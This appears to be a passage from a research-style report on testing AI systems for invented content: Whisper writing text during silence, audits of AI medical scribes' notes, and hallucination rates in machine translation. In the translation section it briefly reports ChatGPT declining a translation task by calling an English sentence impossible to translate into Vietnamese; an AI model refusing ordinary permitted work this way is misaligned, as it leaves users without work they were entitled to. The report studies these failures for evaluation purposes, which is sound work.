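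The same model wrote nothing on 58% of the clips with repeated speech. Zolkepli also tested phrases that Whisper often invents, such as "thank you for watching", in clips where a voice actually says them. The further-trained model got 41.1% of these right, against 68.0% for the version of Whisper it started from. It had learned to write less whether or not anyone was speaking. The spoken phrases came from speech synthesizers, and human voices might give somewhat different figures, but the difference between the two models is large.

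Testing with both kinds of clip is especially important for common inventions because people actually say many of them. A transcript may contain "thank you" because a patient said it at the end of a consultation, or because the system invented it when the microphone was silent. A tester who removes the phrase from every transcript will eliminate the invention but also omit what the patient said.

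### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is a speech detector, a separate program that removes the parts of a recording without speech before transcription. In 2025, Barański and colleagues tested detectors on speech with added noise. One called Silero cut the share of files with detectable inventions from 21.3% to 0.2% and the word error rate from 104.8% to 8.0%. An older detector, WebRTC, reduced the share of files with inventions only to 12.5%.

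A phrase list is used to delete known inventions from the finished transcript. Barański and colleagues combined one with a step that removes loops, which lowered the word error rate to 17.1%, or to 6.5% when they also used Silero. Their count of remaining inventions had to fall to zero because they detected inventions by looking for the same loops and phrases that they removed. They also had to leave "thank you", the most common invention, off the list because people say it so often. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala built their own list from one set of sounds, and it barely helped on others.

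Other methods change the model's internal values while it runs. Aparin and colleagues identified the ten features, out of more than 10,000, that best distinguished clips that got past Whisper's filter from clips that didn't, and pushed those features the other way. This technique, called steering, reduced the failure rate from 86.9% to 27.3%, as measured by Whisper's own confidence scores rather than the text it produced. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala instead removed a small component of the decoder's internal state whenever the model considered silence at all likely.

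The last approach is further training. Zolkepli trained large-v3 on clips without speech and on clips in which a voice says the phrases that the model tends to invent. In 33 pairs of training runs that differed only in whether they included these spoken phrases, including them reduced invented words in 31 pairs and improved recognition of phrases that were actually spoken in 32. The best version wrote words for one of the 42 silent clips (2.4%), and its score on the spoken phrases rose from 69.8% to 82.7%. It still wrote words for 47.8% of a harder set of real recordings without speech, most of which Zolkepli had collected because large-v3 failed on them.

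The following table compares the remedies for large-v3. The before and after figures can be compared within a row but not across studies.

| Remedy | Study | Clips without speech that produced text | Effect on real speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech detector (WhisperX) | Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | 47.2% → 5.2% | No clips lost; English WER 4.1% → 2.7% |
| Phrase list | Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | 47.2% → 44.1% | Can delete phrases that people really said |
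| Removing part of the decoder's state | Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | 47.2% → 4.1% | 1.4% to 2.9% of clips lost; English WER 4.1% → 6.2% |
| Steering | Aparin and colleagues | 86.9% → 27.3% | English WER 2.1% → 3.7%; Chinese character error rate 10.5% → 66.2% |
| Training on silence and spoken phrases | Zolkepli | 61.9% → 2.4% (silence only) | English WER 3.5% → 4.1%; average character error rate in 58 languages 30.5% → 39.8% |

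Based on these numbers, a speech detector is the obvious first step. It takes little computing power, works with any recognizer and did no damage to the speech in this test. However, that speech came from audiobooks, which are very clear recordings. A detector might well discard the words of a patient mumbling at the far side of the room, and these studies did not test for that. *Why Whisper invents words during silence, and how to stop it* (Popular AI, 2026) also recommends starting with speech detection and checking that it doesn't remove quiet voices. If loops persist, it recommends stopping the program from passing earlier text to the next window.

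Testing should cover every language the tool will handle. In the steering tests, Chinese transcription got worse, probably partly because the component that identifies the features had not seen Chinese speech in training. Zolkepli's further-trained versions also got worse on average across 58 languages while their English scores hardly changed, so an English test would have missed most of the decline.

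A company can also lose a remedy when it changes the software that runs the model. Zolkepli notes that vLLM, a popular program for running models in production, has no setting for Whisper's "no speech" filter. A vendor can therefore use a well-tested model and still get much worse results than the published ones.

### Commercial models in late 2026

Most of the evidence so far concerns models that anyone can download, but the leading commercial services have newer ones. OpenAI's *Migrate from Whisper to GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe* (2026) offers existing Whisper customers two replacements dated July. Google released a model in August (Melendo Casado and Leonhard, *Intelligent transcription with Gemini 3.5 Transcribe*, 2026). SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Voice Transcribe 2.0* (2026) followed in September, and Mistral's *Voxtral Transcribe 3* and Microsoft's *MAI-Transcribe-2.5*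 in the first days of December.

Little is known about how often these models invent text. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published independent test of them on audio without speech. Public comparisons rank commercial models mainly by word error rate. In one ranking that The Decoder reported in 2026, ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 led with 2.3%, ahead of Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 2.9% and Mistral's Voxtral Small with 3%. But word error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of words in the correct transcript, so it can't be calculated for a silent clip. A model could therefore lead such a ranking and still insert phrases like "thanks for watching" when nobody is speaking.

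There is some reason to expect improvement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases new models for its Realtime API*, OpenAI's developers reported that the December 2025 version of gpt-4o-mini-transcribe produced 89% fewer hallucinations than whisper-1, the company's hosted version of Whisper. How many remain depends on whisper-1's own rate. If whisper-1 wrote text on 40% of a set of silent clips, an 89% cut would leave about 4%, but if it did so on nearly all of them, about 11% would remain. The 89% figure comes from the vendor and describes an older model than GPT-Transcribe.

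*HalluAudio* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested older general-purpose audio models on a related task, playing them recordings that contained only noise and asking what the speaker says. GPT-4o-Audio answered correctly 6% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 2%. The question wrongly implies that there is a speaker, and transcription services don't normally ask their models such questions. The result is a reason to test the newer models, but it doesn't predict how they will do.

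Many products may also still run on Whisper. Zolkepli counted about 4.6 million monthly downloads of large-v3 in 2026, roughly eight times as many as for the nearest open competitor. OpenAI's undated documentation page *Transcriptions* still lists whisper-1 as an option. A buyer should therefore ask which model and version a product uses, and what the vendor has built around it.

### A test procedure

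Testers should use the finished product, with the same app and microphones that its users will have, because filters and speech detectors often sit outside the model. The clip counts below are suggestions for a modest test that two people could run in a few days. If a tool produces no text on 300 clips without speech, its true failure rate on such clips could still be about 1%.

| Clip type | Clips | Correct transcript |
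|---|---|---|
| Silence recorded in the rooms where people will use the tool | 100 | Empty |
| Background sounds without speech, such as hold music, typing or traffic | 200 | Empty |
| Speech with pauses of 5 to 40 seconds before, within and after it | 100 | The spoken words only |
| Common inventions that someone really says, such as "thank you", with and without silence around them | 100 | The phrase |
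| Words that a speaker repeats on purpose | 50 | The same number of repetitions |
| Quiet, distant, accented or impaired speech | 150 | The spoken words |
| Speech that switches language or contains an instruction, such as "translate this into French" | 50 | The words as spoken |
| Uncut recordings from ordinary use, chosen at random | 50 | The spoken words |

The clips without speech should range from one second to more than a minute, so that some fit into one 30-second window and others don't. The test includes clips with spoken instructions and changes of language because recognizers built on large language models sometimes follow the instructions or translate the speech instead of transcribing it. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* also describes cases in which such models omit most of the speech, so testers should compare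 the length of each transcript with the recording. Only the last row gives an estimate of how often the tool fails in practice, because the other rows contain cases chosen for their difficulty.

A good test runs every clip three times, including once on a different day. A third of the 187 segments that failed in the 2023 study did so in only one of its two runs. Differences between runs show where to look first, but agreement doesn't prove the text is right, because an invented "thank you" can appear in all three.

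For the clips with speech, two people should listen to each recording separately and mark every part of the transcript that corresponds to nothing in the audio. A third person should settle disagreements. Barański and colleagues used this method for their earnings calls, and their first two annotators agreed well (0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The listeners should then go through each recording again to find speech missing from the transcript.

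For each run, record:

- the product, the model and its version, the date, and all settings, including language, randomness, filters and speech detection
- the clip's type and length, and the complete output before anyone tidies it up
- for clips without speech, whether there was any output and, separately, whether it contained words
- for clips with speech, each fabrication and loop with its exact wording and severity, and each omission
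- the number of clips that failed in at least one run, and the number of failed transcripts across all runs

Test results should show invented words and missed speech side by side. Suppose one tool writes words on 2% of the clips without speech but misses 20 of the 100 spoken phrases, while another writes words on 6% and misses one phrase. The second is probably the better choice for subtitles. For a medical record, neither tool is good enough unless a person checks the transcript against the audio, which is possible only if the product keeps the recording.

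## Auditing medical notes written by AI scribes

A medical note is harder to test than a transcript because a good note leaves out most of the conversation and rewords the rest, so reviewers have to judge it claim by claim. Several studies have done this for hundreds of notes, and their headline error rates range from 1.47% to 97%. The scribes differ, but much of the gap comes from what the reviewers counted and how readily they called something an error.

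### From consultation to note

Meijer and de Jong (2026), in *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, describe the scribe in their Amsterdam hospital, which is built into the patient record system Epic:

1. The doctor asks for consent and starts a recording on a phone.
2. At the end of the consultation, the phone uploads the audio, and a speech recognizer transcribes it.
3. A language model drafts a structured note from the transcript and the patient's record.
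4. The draft appears in the record 15 to 60 seconds later, and the doctor corrects and signs it.
5. The system deletes the audio after a week.

An auditor at that hospital therefore has one week to secure the recordings.

Wrong content can enter at several of these steps. The speech recognizer turned pantoprazole, a stomach medicine, into the Dutch word for "plant care". It also has to identify who is speaking, and *Beyond human ears* (Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang, 2025) lists crediting statements to the wrong person as a known failure of AI scribes.

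The note's template is another likely source of invented content. Asgari and colleagues, who worked for the scribe vendor Tortus AI, published the prompts they tested. One has headings for vital signs, physical examination and test results, and requires the model to always record whether the patient has drug allergies. If nobody examined the patient or asked about allergies, the model should leave the heading out or write "not mentioned", and the prompt includes instructions to do so. But in the notes a model learns from, examination findings usually follow a heading like "Physical exam", so its language prior favors writing findings there anyway.

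Missing data has a similar effect. A scribe without access to the patient's record may have to write the note without the patient's name, sex or list of medicines. In an example from Meijer and de Jong, a scribe with access can match a spoken "diuretic" to the patient's prescription for furosemide 20 mg. But access to the record can't supply what nobody says or writes down. A review of 27 articles, which the University of Edinburgh summarized in August 2026, found that scribes can miss gestures, facial expressions and the patient's emotional state.

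### A census of 565 notes

Fox and colleagues put the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes in June and August 2026. In 57 of them, UK clinicians talked to actors playing patients. Another 45 were simulated US appointments. The researchers wrote the other 40, and in 30 of those they planted details that scribes tend to mishandle. Scribes B and C listened to audio. Scribe A received a transcript and produced two notes per consultation, using different templates. The scribes produced 565 notes in total.

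Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 searched every note twelve times. Eleven of the searches were each for one known kind of error, and the twelfth was for anything else. The searches produced 13,678 suspected errors, and the model rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then read the full note and transcript and tried to refute each suspected error. A third model decided when they disagreed. This panel upheld 618 of the 5,898, or about one in ten.

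At least one upheld error appeared in 177 of the 565 notes, or 31.3% (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). This rate covers errors of every kind, so the share of notes with a fabrication is presumably lower. The researchers classified 207 of the 618 findings as wrong versions of something in the source, 181 as additions and 143 as omissions, with the rest misplaced or unclassified. The 618 findings include duplicates, because several searches could find the same error. The researchers estimate about 265 distinct errors.

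No product received a patient record, which in many clinics would have supplied the patient's name and sex. The rate falls to 24.8% when findings of invented identities and dates are excluded. This is not an estimate for a scribe connected to a record, because nobody knows how many of those errors a record would prevent or what new ones it would introduce.

The rate also varied with the material. It was 43.4% for the consultations with actors, 28.3% for the US ones, and 18.3% and 13.5% for the two sets that the researchers wrote. The overall rate therefore depends on the mix of material.

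The rates were 21.3% for Scribe A, 40.4% for Scribe B and 42.3% for Scribe C. Fox and colleagues warn against ranking the products by these figures. Scribe A started from a finished transcript, so it could not make speech recognition errors.

### What the scribes got wrong

The researchers grouped most of the findings into 17 classes. Seven of these came from ten or more consultations:

| Class | Findings | Consultations | Example |
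|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies and medicines | 111 | 33 | The patient answers the allergy question, and the note omits the answer but lists a new prescription |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 34 | A patient who gives his name as John Smith becomes "a 32-year-old woman" |
| Missing diagnosis | 53 | 22 | The clinician tells the patient it looks like gastroenteritis, and the note has only the advice |
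| Invented dates | 44 | 17 | "Yesterday" becomes "August 9, 2026" |
| Examinations that did not happen | 42 | 10 | The note of a telephone call contains examination findings |
| Plans recorded as done | 32 | 11 | A heart tracing still to be booked appears as performed |
| Invented or reversed details of symptoms | 28 | 12 | The symptoms disturb the patient's sleep, which nobody mentioned |

Scribes B and C produced the invented examinations. In each of the ten consultations, the transcript shows that no examination took place, yet a note presents findings as if a clinician had observed them. Later readers will probably give such findings more weight than a patient's own description over the telephone. The researchers could not calculate a rate from these ten consultations because they had no reliable record of which other consultations were remote.

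Some of the medication errors look like ordinary misrecognitions. Cetraben, a skin cream, became cetirizine, an antihistamine. In another note, a dose of up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets became 500 mg, half the prescribed maximum. In the most dangerous example, Scribe B invented an aspirin allergy for a patient with chest pain, whose answer to a question about allergies is inaudible on the recording. A doctor who relied on that note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

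Inaudible names produced similar results. Scribe C called one patient "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. In all the identity findings, the product filled a gap with something specific instead of marking it as unknown. The researchers did not count how often the products correctly left such gaps open.

The missing diagnoses all came from Scribe A, in both of its templates, which suggests a problem with the format of its notes. Most of the ten smaller classes come from only a few consultations. For example, all 18 findings about illnesses assigned to the wrong relative come from a single consultation. Such classes show that an error is possible but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

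### Whether clinicians agreed with the findings

Fox, a physician, reviewed 21 of the upheld findings without knowing the panel's verdicts and agreed with 20. A clinician from outside the study agreed with all 12 findings in a separate sample. The samples also contained 13 suspected errors that the panel had rated as important but rejected, and the two clinicians judged all 13 to be genuine.

The clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw. This may mean that nearly all the upheld findings are real and that the panel also rejects many real errors, or that the clinicians tended to agree with whatever had been flagged. Including some flags known to be false would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

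### How the reviewer's instruction changes the rate

Fox and colleagues then measured how much their results depended on the review standard, the rule for deciding whether a suspected error counts. They had Claude Opus 5 review the 1,295 suspected errors in 115 of the notes again, changing only the instruction and keeping the model, evidence and settings the same.

Under the original instruction, the model had to refute a suspected error if that was at all defensible, and reject it when in doubt. Normal documentation habits, justified medical inferences and clinically immaterial differences did not count as errors. The new instruction described an informal check before signing, with the question "would you flag this back to the person who wrote it?" Under this instruction, minor and arguable points also counted.

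| Reviewer | Instruction | Suspected errors upheld | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Skeptical | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Skeptical | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Full panel of models | Skeptical | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Check before signing | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The researchers call the skeptical instruction "strict" and the other "lenient." These names are easy to misread because the strict reviewer is harder to convince that the scribe made an error, and so gives the scribe a better score.

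The instruction alone raised the share of suspected errors that were upheld from 9.3% to 79.0%. With the skeptical instruction, replacing one model with the other doubled the share of failing notes, while the panel arrangement made almost no difference. In this sample, the second review upheld all 134 errors that the panel had upheld, plus 889 more.

The effect was largest for matters of judgment. The panel upheld 4.3% of the complaints about text under the wrong heading, while the pre-signing check upheld 88.5%. For the kind of error the panel upheld most often, the share upheld by the pre-signing check was between two and three times as high. Across the full census, the panel upheld 32.2% of suspected wrong doses and measurements and 24.6% of suspected fabrications, but only 6.1% of suspected omissions. A model can check a dose against the transcript, but to confirm an omission it must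 also judge whether the missing fact belonged in the note.

The researchers had a model examine 40 of the rejected omissions, and it found that the panel had rejected 10 of them because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. That may be enough for a doctor who reads the whole note, but one who checks only the allergy section will not see an allergy mentioned under family history.

Two studies by scribe vendors, which Fox and colleagues cite, also found that measured error rates depend on how notes are reviewed. Vachhani and colleagues' rate of unsupported content for one set of notes fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when they counted reasonable medical inferences as supported. Bergman and colleagues reported errors in 24.4% of another set of notes with an automated reviewer and 6.2% with clinicians working unaided.

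The 28% figure is closer to the share of sampled notes with an error that is hard to dispute, and the 97% figure is closer to the share in which a careful colleague would want to change something. Neither is the true failure rate. A hospital needs a figure nearer the lower one to estimate the risk to patients, and nearer the higher one to estimate how much editing its doctors will have to do.

### Limits of the census

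All the consultations were mock or scripted, in English, and from primary care or outpatient clinics. Real consultations are longer and messier, which could raise the rates, but access to patient records could lower them. The products had no visible version numbers, and vendors change them often, so the figures apply only to three unnamed products as they were in the summer of 2026.

The count also depends heavily on one model. Claude Opus 5 searched for the errors, discarded 7,780 of them as unimportant and was part of the panel that judged the rest. Nobody checked the discarded errors or measured how many the searches missed. The panel ran only once, so the variation between runs is unknown. The two clinicians saw only 33 of the 618 upheld findings.

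The researchers' company, Composo, sells tools for evaluating AI systems, so it could benefit from their advice that buyers ask how a vendor measured its error rate. They declare this interest and have published their prompts, all 618 findings and the matching transcript passages. They withheld the text of the scribes' notes because of the products' terms of service, and they don't name the products. Outsiders can therefore repeat the method on other notes but can't fully check the original counts.

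### Physicians reviewing their own notes

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a pilot at the University of California, Davis, that, unlike the census, included real patients. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and filled in a short survey about 356 of the drafts.

| Problem | Notes affected |
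|---|---|
| Omitted something the physician would have included | 64 (18.0%) |
| Contained made-up information that nobody had discussed | 41 (11.5%) |
| Included or misattributed something from the visit by mistake | 33 (9.3%) |
| Showed possible bias against a group of patients | 4 (1.1%) |

The physicians rated each problem from 0 to 5 for the harm it could cause if nobody corrected it. In 19 notes (5.3%), at least one problem scored 4 or 5. One of these notes wrongly recorded that the patient had diabetes, and another had an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain. In a milder case, a note listed a spouse's anxiety medicine as the patient's.

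Of the 356 notes, 114 (32%) had some problem, which is close to the 31.3% in the census. The match is probably a coincidence, because the two studies covered different products and patients and counted problems differently. The omission rates are a little easier to compare, since both studies give the share of notes with at least one omission, which was 18% in the pilot and 15.4% in the census.

The physicians checked the notes from memory, typically about four hours after the visit, and not against a recording. A fluent note is hard to check from memory, and the Edinburgh review mentions clinicians who later did not recognize their own notes. The physicians had also volunteered to try the scribe, and most reviewed fewer than the 20 notes requested. They may have missed errors, or picked the visits they remembered best.

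The vendor supplied editing figures for 960 of the notes. Physicians left 143 of these (14.9%) unchanged and altered a median of 9% of the words. Some of the unedited notes may have needed no changes, so the figures don't measure how many errors the physicians overlooked.

### Why 1.47% and 31.3% can both be right

Asgari and colleagues counted hallucinations and omissions by sentence in 18 experiments with 25 consultations each. Most of the consultations came from a collection of UK consultations with actors that Fox and colleagues also used. Two doctors checked every sentence of every note, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. They marked 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) as hallucinated and 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%) as omitted.

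The average note had 29 sentences, each of which could go wrong. If 1.47% of sentences are hallucinated and the errors fall at random, the chance that a note has none is 0.9853 multiplied by itself 29 times, or about 65%. About 35% of the notes would then contain at least one. The same calculation gives the other rows of this table, where a major error is one that could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected it:

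| Error | Share of sentences | Average per note | Notes with at least one, if errors fall at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated sentence | 1.47% | 0.42 | 35% |
| Major hallucination | 0.65% | 0.19 | 17% |
| Omitted sentence | 3.45% | 3.8 | 98% |
| Major omission | 0.58% | 0.64 | 47% |

Errors tend to cluster in difficult consultations, so the real shares are probably lower than those in the last column. A rate of 1.47% per sentence is still compatible with a census in which nearly a third of the notes fail.

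The average note had nine times as many omissions as hallucinations. The omission rate per sentence is only about twice the hallucination rate because omissions are counted as a share of the sentences in the transcript, which has far more sentences than the note. But doctors classed 44% of the hallucinations as major and only 16.7% of the omissions.

The 1.47% is an average over very different set-ups of one model, an older version of GPT-4, so a buyer can learn little from it about the set-up on sale. In one experiment, meant to improve precision, the model broke the transcript into separate facts and wrote the note from those. It produced 54 hallucinations in 25 notes. A later set-up with refined instructions produced three. The total of 450 notes also seems to include 25 that clinicians wrote for comparison.

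All the researchers worked for Tortus AI. They refined their prompts by testing them repeatedly on the same kind of consultation, and apparently on the same consultations, so their best results may not hold up on new material.

### Errors in notes written by people

An AI scribe's note that fails an audit might have no more errors than the note a person would have written. People forget things, mix up details and, out of habit, record examinations they didn't do. The census includes no human-written notes, and the studies that compare the two kinds of notes disagree.

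Asgari and colleagues also had clinicians write notes from the transcripts, and checked those notes in the same way. The clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions. The task was unusual for the clinicians because they had not taken part in the consultations. Asgari and colleagues also cite an earlier study that found an average of one error and four omissions per human-written note, and they conclude that their best set-ups do better. This comparison is weak because the two studies used different reviewers and counting rules.

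Fox and colleagues describe two studies in which human notes did better than those written by AI scribes. In a vendor's study, Palm and colleagues found hallucinations in 31% of notes by the vendor's scribe and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. Reviewers answered a single yes-or-no question about each note, and they probably defined hallucination broadly, since they found it in a fifth of physicians' notes. In a study by Reddy and colleagues, 30 raters who did not know who had written each note compared eleven scribes with 18 human note-takers on five standard cases. The human notes scored higher on every aspect of quality. The study measured general quality, so it doesn't show whether scribes or humans invent more.

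Clinicians omit a great deal from their notes. Topaz and colleagues cite a study of home nursing in which nurses did not record about half of the problems they discussed with patients. The nurses left out some of these problems deliberately because they considered them minor or outside their role.

On this evidence, AI scribes are not clearly more accurate than clinicians, and it is uncertain whether they are less accurate. An audit can settle the question at a particular site by including clinicians' notes of the same consultations and not telling reviewers who wrote each note.

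### Cases from patients and the press

Healthwatch's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) collected 44 stories from people in England who chose to write in. Several had found errors that staff had missed. One patient, a healthcare professional, reported a wrong diagnosis in a summary. Staff eventually corrected it and called it a typo. Another person found a clinic letter more accurate than some earlier ones.

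In *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record*, Gefen (2026) retells a case first reported by the Australian broadcaster ABC. After surgery for kidney stones, Rebecca Green read her urologist's letter to her family doctor. According to the letter, she was taking small doses of psychedelic mushrooms, which might explain earlier bleeding around the kidney. Green had never taken them and feared the claim could affect a compensation case over a work injury. The urologist apologized and corrected the letter but could not determine how the claim got there. Only a recording could show whether the AI scribe misheard something or invented the claim.

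| Error | Who noticed | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Use of psychedelic mushrooms | The patient | Gefen |
| Wrong diagnosis in a summary | The patient | Healthwatch |
| Advice to continue Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed | Not stated | The Next Web |
| A prescribed drug replaced by one with a similar name | Not stated | The Next Web |
| Missing instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medicine | Not stated | The Next Web |
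| "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a cardiology note, after the patient described having had cancer | The cardiologists | Meijer and de Jong |

The Prozac entry was invented, unless the scribe took it from the patient's record. If so, it is an exception to the view in The Next Web that the tools only got real sentences slightly wrong. The Next Web article draws on a Guardian report.

These cases show that such errors reach patients and that patients catch some of them. They can't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many notes the people who wrote in had received, or how many patients never read theirs. They also can't show what share of errors clinicians catch, because they include only errors that clinicians missed. Healthwatch considers it unclear whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians.

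### Evidence of benefit

Clinicians adopt scribes mainly to save time, and studies fairly consistently find that they do, though the amount varies. *Beyond Time Saved* (Ekstrom, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 23 studies, 14 of which together showed a moderate reduction in documentation work, but the studies were generally of low quality. At the US health system Kaiser Permanente, more than 7,000 physicians reportedly saved nearly 16,000 hours in ten weeks, or about 14 minutes per physician per week. Topaz and colleagues cite one study with a median saving of 2.6 minutes per appointment and another with 34 seconds per note. *The Silent Consultation, Where's Wally? & Nobody's Story* (Hassey and Gooch, 2026) reports that an NHS evaluation of more than 17,000 encounters found savings of two to three minutes per consultation and 23.5% more time spent directly with patients. Gefen describes a study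 of 263 US clinicians, without a control group, in which the share reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. Meijer and de Jong found about 30% less documentation time per visit and better eye contact with patients, but waiting for each draft and checking it lengthened the gap between appointments.

### Consultations to include in an audit

Auditors can choose what to test based on the failures found so far. Staff can act out most of the test consultations, so an audit doesn't have to start with real patients.

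| Consultation | What to look for in the note |
|---|---|
| A telephone call about a rash or a sore throat | Examination findings or vital signs |
| Noise over the patient's name or the answer about allergies | A specific name, sex or allergy |
| A treatment that the clinician proposes and then withdraws | The withdrawn treatment recorded as given |
| A choice between two drugs, or a test still to be booked | Both drugs prescribed, or the test already done |
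| Vague times such as "last December" | An exact date or year |
| A working diagnosis mentioned in passing | No diagnosis |
| A patient who talks about a relative's illness and medicines | The illness or medicines recorded as the patient's own |
| Ordinary consultations chosen at random | Any unsupported claim or important omission |

Only the last row can be used to estimate how often the scribe fails in ordinary use. If the product normally has access to patient records, the test should include realistic records, some of which conflict with what the patient says. The auditor should keep the recording, the transcript and the unedited draft of every note.

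An audit is also more informative if the same reviewers apply two written rules, one counting only errors that are hard to dispute and one counting anything they would want corrected before signing. The difference between the two results shows how much of the failure rate is a matter of opinion.

The census of 565 notes cost about $530 in model calls, so an automated first pass is affordable. Playing the audio to the products takes longer because it has to be done in real time. Small audits give only rough estimates. The sample of 115 notes had a failure rate of 27.8%, with a confidence interval from 20.5% to 36.6%. An audit of that size can reveal a bad product, but it can't reliably distinguish two products whose true failure rates are ten percentage points apart.

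## Testing machine translation

A translation should keep all of its source's content, so it is easier to decide what counts as an addition than it is in a clinical note. But most people who need a translation can't read the original to check it.

### What the inventions look like

Readers can spot some inventions from the translation alone, but need to know both languages to spot others. In *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026), Vasileva and Sim of Language Weaver, a commercial translation provider, sort added content by how far it departs from the source. In *Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (2025), Wu, Liu and colleagues also count output in the wrong language. The table combines the two schemes and adds a category for changed details.

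| Kind | Example | Could someone who reads only the translation notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition loop | Italian output that repeats "aspetta" ("wait") over and over | Yes |
| Wrong language, untranslated text or a comment by the model | Chinese output when the user asked for Japanese | Usually |
| Detached | "The staff were very friendly and helpful" for a sentence about the view from a window | Only if it clashes with the surrounding text |
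| Partly detached | A correct translation followed by a sentence that the source lacks | Seldom |
| Small addition | "North Korea's" inserted before "nuclear and ballistic missile program" | Almost never |
| Changed name, number or negation | "50 mg" for "5 mg" | Only if the result is implausible |

A changed number is usually a misreading of something in the source, so testers should count it separately from additions.

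Some additions are part of good translation. Vasileva and Sim found that a model expanded the British "A&E" to the Italian for "emergency room", which Italian readers need. They also accept "Al's shop was around the corner" for "Al's was around the corner". From that sentence alone, Al's could also be a bar, so a cautious reviewer would label "shop" as "inferred" and look for support elsewhere in the text.

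### Causes in the training data

Early researchers deliberately provoked invented content. In 2018, Katherine Lee and colleagues made small changes to sentences and looked for translations that became drastically worse. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) used their method with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation. A failure was counted when the translation of the original sentence scored at least 20 and that of the altered sentence at most 3. In an example from *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023), a slightly altered English sentence about Republicans Abroad and convention delegates was translated into Chinese as a website notice about the right to delete comments.

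In 2021, Raunak and colleagues linked such collapses to training sentences that the model had memorized. They also showed that mismatched sentence pairs in the training data can cause a model to invent content even when the input is unaltered. Developers collect many of these pairs automatically from the web. If the same stock sentence appears as the "translation" of many unrelated sentences, a model can learn to produce it largely regardless of the source.

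The sentence about friendly staff may be such a case. Vasileva and Sim found it 104 times among 380 faulty translations in a public test set. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2022) describes the set as real output from a German-English model. Vasileva and Sim suspected that the data was synthetic, but the model more likely memorized the line from hotel reviews.

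### The 2023 study of multilingual models

Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023), in *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, tested models that each handle about 100 languages. They translated Wikipedia sentences between English and 32 other languages, which gives 64 directions. They counted a translation as invented if it was almost independent of the source or contained a loop, so small additions don't appear in these averages:

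| Model | Languages with little training text (16 directions) | Medium (38) | Plenty (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2M, smallest version | 15.2% | 0.25% | 0.025% |
| M2M, largest version | 11.2% | 0.03% | 0% |
| SMaLL100, a compact model trained from M2M | 2.4% | 0.06% | 0.005% |

A few translation directions with very high rates raise the averages in the first column. For the largest M2M model, the median was only 2.2%. Translating out of English was riskier than translating into it. For the smallest version, the rates were 6.2% out of English and 1.8% into English. Invented content was no more common in medical text than in Wikipedia text, unlike in the older experiment by Müller and colleagues, probably because M2M was trained on 7.5 billion sentence pairs on all kinds of subjects.

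SMaLL100 has a much smaller decoder than M2M, which may make it depend more on the source text. Its training also gave every language equal weight. Its translations were not necessarily better overall.

More than one in eight of the invented translations in Tamil contained toxic language, and the researchers found exactly the same sentences in the web data used to train the models.

ChatGPT is missing from the table because the main detector requires access to a model's internal values. But the researchers compared its failure rate with the others' on sentences with misspellings, wrong capitals or an extra word at the start. For languages with little training text, ChatGPT failed on 0.06% of these sentences and the largest M2M model on 0.30%. For languages with a medium amount, ChatGPT failed on 0.18% and M2M on 0.02%. Neither failed on the languages with the most text.

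The conventional models often got stuck repeating the same text, which ChatGPT never did in this test. Instead, ChatGPT sometimes wrote in the wrong language, added text or declined the task. In one case, it replied that an English sentence was impossible to translate into Vietnamese. Most of its failures disappeared when the researchers ran the same sentence again. The test used the March 2023 version of ChatGPT, so the results are useful for recognizing kinds of failure but not for estimating current failure rates.

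### Rates for language models used as translators

Wu and colleagues, most of whom work at Alibaba, had four commercial models translate about 4 million English sentences into eleven widely used languages. The models were GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen3-Max. Three language models screened the 16 million translations, and professional linguists checked the ones they flagged. The linguists confirmed 5,435 failures, or about one in 3,000 translations. The true rate is higher if the screening missed any failures.

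Many of these failures contain no invented facts. About two-thirds of the failures from GPT-4o mini and Gemini were translations into the wrong language, such as Chinese instead of Japanese. Additions made up 69% of Qwen3-Max's failures. One Chinese translation of "So I got a Sky Q Mini Box for upstairs" adds that the speaker bought the box on Tmall, a Chinese shopping site.

The failure rate also varied with text length. It was highest, at about 0.24%, for texts under 50 characters. It was lowest for texts of 100 to 499 characters and rose again for longer texts.

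The study is better known for much higher figures, which come from a benchmark the researchers built from the confirmed failures. The 17 models tested on it failed between 33% and 84% of the time. Slator's *Alibaba Flags Hallucination Risks in Multilingual AI Translation* reported these results under the heading "High Hallucination Rates Across the Board". The benchmark contains only sentences on which one of the original four models had already failed, so its figures can help to compare models but don't show how often ordinary translations go wrong.

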